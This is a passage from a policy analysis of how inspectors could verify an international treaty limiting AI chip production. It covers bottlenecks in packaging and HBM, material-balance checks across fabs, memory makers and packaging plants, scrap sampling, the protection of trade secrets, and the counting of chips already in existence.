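Negotiators who chose the scarcest step at the end of 2024 would have chosen packaging. A year later, they would have chosen memory. Suppose they had frozen the supply of one component at its level in a given quarter, and the four American designers had then bought everything that other customers had left or bought. The designers could have increased their use by these amounts:

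| Supply frozen at the level of | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2% | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 19% | 3% |

A freeze on packaging would have limited output more than a freeze on high-bandwidth memory in 2024, but less in 2025. In either year, AI chip designers could have increased their use of advanced logic about tenfold by displacing phone and PC chips.

If a treaty allows fewer packages than the available dies and memory could fill, packaging becomes the bottleneck, whatever was scarce before. The danger is that a firm could stockpile the surplus dies and memory. Suppose the firm from the first example may make only 600,000 packages a year but keeps buying as many components as before. Each year it would have enough left over for another 400,000 accelerators, and after two years it could quickly package 800,000. A company would normally cut its orders instead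 of paying for parts it couldn't use, but a government that planned to leave the treaty might pay it to keep buying.

Besides scarcity, a high AI share is a reason to choose a step, because inspectors have fewer unrelated products to sort through and a limit disrupts fewer other industries. Based on Epoch AI's shares for 2025, inspectors would examine about 115 packaging wafers for every 100 that the four designers used, compared with about 1,000 logic wafers for every 100 used. Packaging kept this advantage after it stopped limiting output, as AI chips still took 84% of the packaging lines' capacity in late 2025, when the lines had room to spare.

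The scarce step can also differ between countries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. It expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Huawei could respond by putting more logic silicon in each chip, and Epoch AI thinks SMIC's wafer output could then replace memory as the limit. A treaty that relied on China's HBM shortage in 2026 might therefore need to count China's logic wafers in 2028.

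## Checking one count against another in a treaty

A treaty can have inspectors count at several steps and check the figures against each other, because every good die that leaves a fab should later turn up in an accelerator, a storeroom or a scrap bin. A cheat then has to falsify several sets of records consistently, often at plants owned by different companies in different countries.

### What the proposals would monitor

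*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication onward, including logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly. A technical body would track each new AI chip through sale and transport to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

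The treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and add some new ones, but would stop them from stockpiling chips to use after leaving the treaty. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to a future annex. It doesn't specify whether the limit would weight chips by their computing power, although *Article II*, a web version of the treaty's definitions from If Anyone Builds It, already measures clusters of chips by adding up their total processing performance (TPP).

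Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives more detail on methods. Most of them have been in use for decades at nuclear plants and missile factories. At a fab, they would include:

- regular reports on the AI chips it makes and the chipmaking machines it has
- instruments on the machines that record how much they produce
- checks on its purchases of materials and equipment
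- a permanent watch on the exits, for undeclared chips going out or machine parts coming in
- comparison of the building with its declared plans, to find secret rooms

Once the chips reach a data centre or warehouse, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Baker offers the scheme as proof that such checks are possible and does not recommend it as policy.

Watching the exits is the hardest of these methods to transfer from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle that left a former missile plant and was large enough to carry a missile. A die the size of the H100's weighs about 1.5 grams. An employee who carried out little more than a kilogram a day could remove 300,000 dies in a year, so inspectors at a fab would have to depend more on the accounts than the missile inspectors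 did.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a rougher check, in which inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most it could produce. This would expose a fab that reported half its real output, but not one that lied about its yield, because the same machines print both good and bad dies.

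*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal false production figures. It also argues that inspectors should follow chips instead of searching for data centres, because developers are getting better at splitting one training run between sites, and a country could use many small data centres that are each hard to find.

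Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the draft treaty, the last two works above and a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, but not Baker's 2023 report. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it. The proposal by Harack and colleagues (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is one of two that combine production tracking with fab inspections and a register of chip locations. None of the comparison's categories covers checking one step's output against the next step's input.

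The draft treaty has one of the two caps. The other comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. Its rules would set "how many chips can be produced and/or sold", so they would count chips rather than wafers or memory stacks. If the rules limited only sales, a country could stockpile as many unsold chips as it liked.

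### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, what the operator throws away and what remains in stock. This is a material balance, and anything left over needs an explanation. For an accelerator with two dies and eight stacks, the balances are:

- wafers × dies per wafer = good dies + scrapped dies
- dies received = 2 × good packages + dies in failed packages + increase in stock
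- stacks received = 8 × good packages + stacks in failed packages + increase in stock

The first check applies at the fab and the other two at the packaging plant. Wafers that break during production count as scrap. Inspectors would also check that the packaging plant receives as many dies as the fab ships, and do the same for memory stacks.

The equations have to include stock because production takes time. If dies leave the fab ten weeks before the finished accelerators ship, a firm that makes a million accelerators a year has about 385,000 dies in between at any time. If output is steady, this stock stays constant and doesn't affect the balance. If output grows by half in a year, the stock rises by about 190,000 dies, and an inspector who compared only the annual totals would think those dies were missing.

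Inspectors therefore have to count the stock from time to time. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this once a year at most of the 700 facilities it safeguards. Counting the stock at a large facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and the plant usually shuts down for the count. A packaging plant might be able to shut down for this, but a leading-edge fab always has months' worth of unfinished wafers on its lines, so inspectors would need to count them from the machines' records while production continued.

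The nuclear record is encouraging, but hardly any country has put material balance to the test. Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did, perhaps because the accounts deterred them. Countries that cheated built undeclared facilities instead. In three of the four cases where the IAEA investigated such facilities, it learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies.

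Uranium enrichment also scatters distinctive particles that nuclear inspectors can detect some distance away. Chip inspectors would have no such physical evidence of how many good dies a fab produced.

### What could be missing from a million packages

Suppose a packaging plant declares one million good accelerators in a year, each with two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The calculations below treat the fab and the packaging plant separately and assume that inventories don't change. The fab calculations also ignore packaging losses.

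The accelerators contain 2 million dies. At a yield of 65%, the fab must have printed:

2,000,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3.08 million dies

If inspectors know only that the yield was between 60% and 70%, the number of good dies could be from 1.85 million to 2.15 million. The difference is about 308,000 dies, enough for 154,000 accelerators.

The packaging plant's yield affects the number of stacks it needs. The million good accelerators contain 8 million stacks, and the failed ones contain more:

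- at a yield of 95%: 8,000,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 8.42 million stacks
- at a yield of 99%: 8,000,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 8.08 million stacks

A plant that reported 95% but achieved 99% could buy 8.42 million stacks and have about 340,000 left over, enough for 42,500 accelerators.

The gap is larger for dies because fab yields are lower and harder to predict, but the packaging gap could be more dangerous. A packaging plant with spare stacks would probably have spare dies too, since it buys both for the packages it expects to lose. It could assemble them without a hidden packaging plant, report about 42,000 working accelerators as failures and sell them secretly.

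#### How far the counts check each other

At an honest fab, the packaging plant's count reduces the number of dies that could be missing. If the plant used 2 million good dies, the fab's yield must have been above 60%, because a 60% yield would have given only 1.85 million. At most about 154,000 dies could then be missing, half the number possible without the plant's count.

A dishonest fab could pass this check by understating its yield. It could process enough wafers for 3.33 million dies, report a yield of 60% and send 2 million dies to the packaging plant. If the true yield were 70%, the fab would keep 333,000 good dies, and the two plants' figures would still agree.

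The memory count is a better safeguard against this kind of cheating. Using 308,000 hidden dies would require 1.23 million hidden stacks, and the packaging plant in the example could supply only 340,000. That would limit the cheater to about 42,500 secret accelerators unless a memory maker also cheated. If inspectors were equally unsure of the memory maker's yield, it could hide 1.23 million stacks, just enough for the hidden dies.

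At present, a fab in Taiwan and a memory plant in South Korea would usually have to collude to falsify their counts so that they still matched. In China, however, one government has authority over the fabs, the memory makers and the packagers. Samsung makes wafers and memory and also does packaging, so it could adjust all three sets of records itself. Cross-checks between plants are weakest in these cases, and inspectors would have to look more closely inside each plant.

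#### Counting the scrap

Inspectors can close most of both gaps by counting what the plants scrap. In the first example, a fab that reports a 60% yield is claiming 1.23 million scrapped dies. If the true yield is 70%, it has only 920,000, so inspectors would find 308,000 fewer than it claimed.

The fab could print extra bad dies to fill the bins. At 60 dies per wafer, that would take about 5,100 extra wafers, which would appear in the wafer count. Or it could put good dies in the bins and take them out later. To detect this, inspectors would have to retest some of the scrap.

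They wouldn't have to retest much of it. Baker gives a formula for the number of items that inspectors need to examine, here for a single round of inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here *N* is the total number of items, *M* is the number that break the rules and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. If a quarter of the 1.23 million scrapped dies work, retesting eight at random gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding a working one. For the same chance, they need to retest about 230 if 1% work and about 2,300 if 0.1% work. Inspectors have to choose the dies themselves and judge them by the treaty's own definition of a good die.

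The plant would also have to destroy the scrap while inspectors watched. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus finished chips already count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. The parties could extend this rule to loose dies, memory stacks and failed packages.

If inspectors could verify the scrap to within 1%, the gaps would shrink as follows:

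| | Scrap the plant reports | Unexplained before counting scrap | Unexplained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies, at a reported yield of 60% | 1.23 million dies | 308,000 dies (154,000 accelerators) | 12,300 dies (6,150 accelerators) |
| Stacks, at a reported yield of 95% | 421,000 stacks | 340,000 stacks (42,500 accelerators) | 4,200 stacks (about 530 accelerators) |

The 1% error should apply to the scrap, not to everything the plant receives. The American licence exception for HBM sent to Chinese packaging plants allows a discrepancy of 1% of the stacks shipped. For a plant that receives 8.42 million stacks, that would be 84,000 stacks, enough for 10,500 accelerators.

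#### How much error a treaty can accept

Whether 530 missing accelerators matter depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If they were B300s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, they would take nearly seven years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which 42,500 B300s would finish in a month. Counting the scrap would therefore make a secret training run of that size impractical, at least with this plant's output alone.

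But the draft treaty sets a much lower limit. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 530 B300s would reach in less than a month and even 35 would reach in about a year. No factory accounts could be accurate to 35 accelerators in a million, so the treaty would also need the other measures in the draft, such as monitoring known data centres and restricting AI research.

The gaps also grow with output. The packaging wafers that the four largest American chip designers used in 2025 could have carried about 8 million B300s. At that scale, every figure in the table would be eight times as large. One country could collect all the missing accelerators only if plants around the world cheated on its behalf, which is unlikely. A country with a large chip industry of its own could collect them more easily.

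Satellites might not find the missing accelerators either. In 16-bit computing speed, 42,500 B300s equal about 97,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government worked hard to hide it.

### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers' most obvious objection is that a material balance reveals their yields, since yield is the number of working dies divided by the number printed. TSMC would be particularly reluctant to show these figures to Chinese inspectors, and SMIC to American ones. The draft treaty lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

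Baker points out that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Nuclear inspectors also work without seeing most of the research behind the centrifuges and missiles. Wasil and colleagues propose similarly limited access for AI inspectors, who would see enough to detect a violation and little else.

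This can work only partly for yields, because someone on the inspection team has to see the two numbers. But the treaty could require inspectors to keep their records at the plant and to report only whether the balance closed and, if it didn't, by how much it was off. The technical body could also send inspectors from countries with no chip industry of their own.

The IAEA also uses "mailbox declarations". A plant operator records its figures in a form it can't change later, then keeps the material on site for a set period. Inspectors may arrive at any time during that period to check the figures against the material. A fab could likewise seal the test results for each wafer and hold its scrap for two weeks. Inspectors would open only the results for the wafers they picked, so they would see a small part of the fab's data, and the fab couldn't know in advance which part.

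A leaked yield figure would do limited damage, because it wouldn't show a rival how to copy the process. A leaked chip layout would do much more damage, but inspectors need to see each layout only once, which makes it easier to protect.

### The cost of inspecting ordinary chips

AI chips used only about a tenth of the leading-edge wafers in 2025, so inspectors at a fab would spend most of their time on chips that the treaty doesn't restrict. According to the draft treaty, there would be few side effects, because inspectors can recognise an AI chip by its large amount of HBM and its specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. But inspectors at a fab couldn't use HBM to identify AI chips, because it is added only during packaging.

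Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a fab processes a million wafers a year and labels 5,000 wafers of AI dies as phone processors, enough for 85,000 B300s at 17 accelerators per wafer. By Baker's formula, checking about 460 wafers at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 5,000, and checking 920 would give them a 99% chance. Most checks can be quick, because a wafer with about 600 small dies looks very different from one with 60 large ones. Checking designs that split an accelerator into small dies would take longer.

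There are few enough plants to inspect regularly. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs when Baker wrote. Inspecting all of them every month would take fewer than 1,000 visits a year, compared with the IAEA's 2,900 inspections in the field. Memory and packaging plants would add to this, but many of the fabs make only older chips and wouldn't need monthly visits.

Interrupting production could cost far more than the inspectors' salaries. Baker estimates that inspections would cost the world economy about as much in total as nuclear inspections do, but the estimate assumes that inspectors never have to stop a fab. This is a good reason to count wafers with instruments on the machines and to do most other checks on finished wafers and scrap, which have left the production line.

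### Plants in countries that don't join

The draft treaty would press countries to join by restricting sales to non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make those chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If that wasn't enough, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence.

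Members could usually trade AI chips among themselves, but even they would need the whole executive council's agreement to transfer any equipment for making the chips. Otherwise a country could join, build its own chip industry with imported machines and then leave.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments, including China's, don't recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect the plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement. It might object more strongly to one that covered Taiwan's most important industry, although it would also gain the right to know what TSMC was making.

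If a country with only one step of production refused to join, the rest of the balance would still work. If South Korea stayed out, for example, inspectors at packaging plants in Taiwan could still count the HBM stacks that arrived and compare them with the accelerators that left. They wouldn't know how many other stacks the Korean plants had made or where those had gone. The members could forbid their packagers to use memory from uninspected plants. South Korea's memory makers would then lose their main customers, but the packagers would lose most of their HBM, so neither side could tolerate the ban for long.

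A non-member that could do every step itself would be a much greater problem. Refusing to sell it new machines would slow the growth of its chip production, but it could keep using the ones it had. China is the only likely example outside the American-led supply chain, and the draft treaty assumes that no agreement can work without both China and the United States.

### Chips made before counting began

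A material balance starts from an opening stock, and the parties would have to take much of that stock on trust. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that existed when they wrote. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

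Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million accelerators unaccounted for, more than six times as many as the 308,000 unexplained dies could make. In the first years of a treaty, errors in counting the opening stock could therefore matter more than errors in counting new production.

The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site and to register the type, number and location of the chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft relies on police, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips that owners don't declare.

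Inspectors could also apply the material balance to past production. If TSMC, the memory makers and the packagers opened their old records, inspectors could estimate how many accelerators each chip designer had received and compare that with what the owners declared. They couldn't recount scrap that the plants had thrown away, so the old yields would remain uncertain. The records would be least reliable where someone had lied about the customer, as Sophgo allegedly did for Huawei.

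Old chips become less important over time. The draft puts their typical working life at only a few years, and newer designs do several times as much computing. But if the treaty succeeds in limiting new chips, hidden ones will lose value more slowly. Aging helps even less with chips, dies and memory in storage, which don't wear out through use. A government that planned to cheat could keep them there until inspectors had stopped looking for them.
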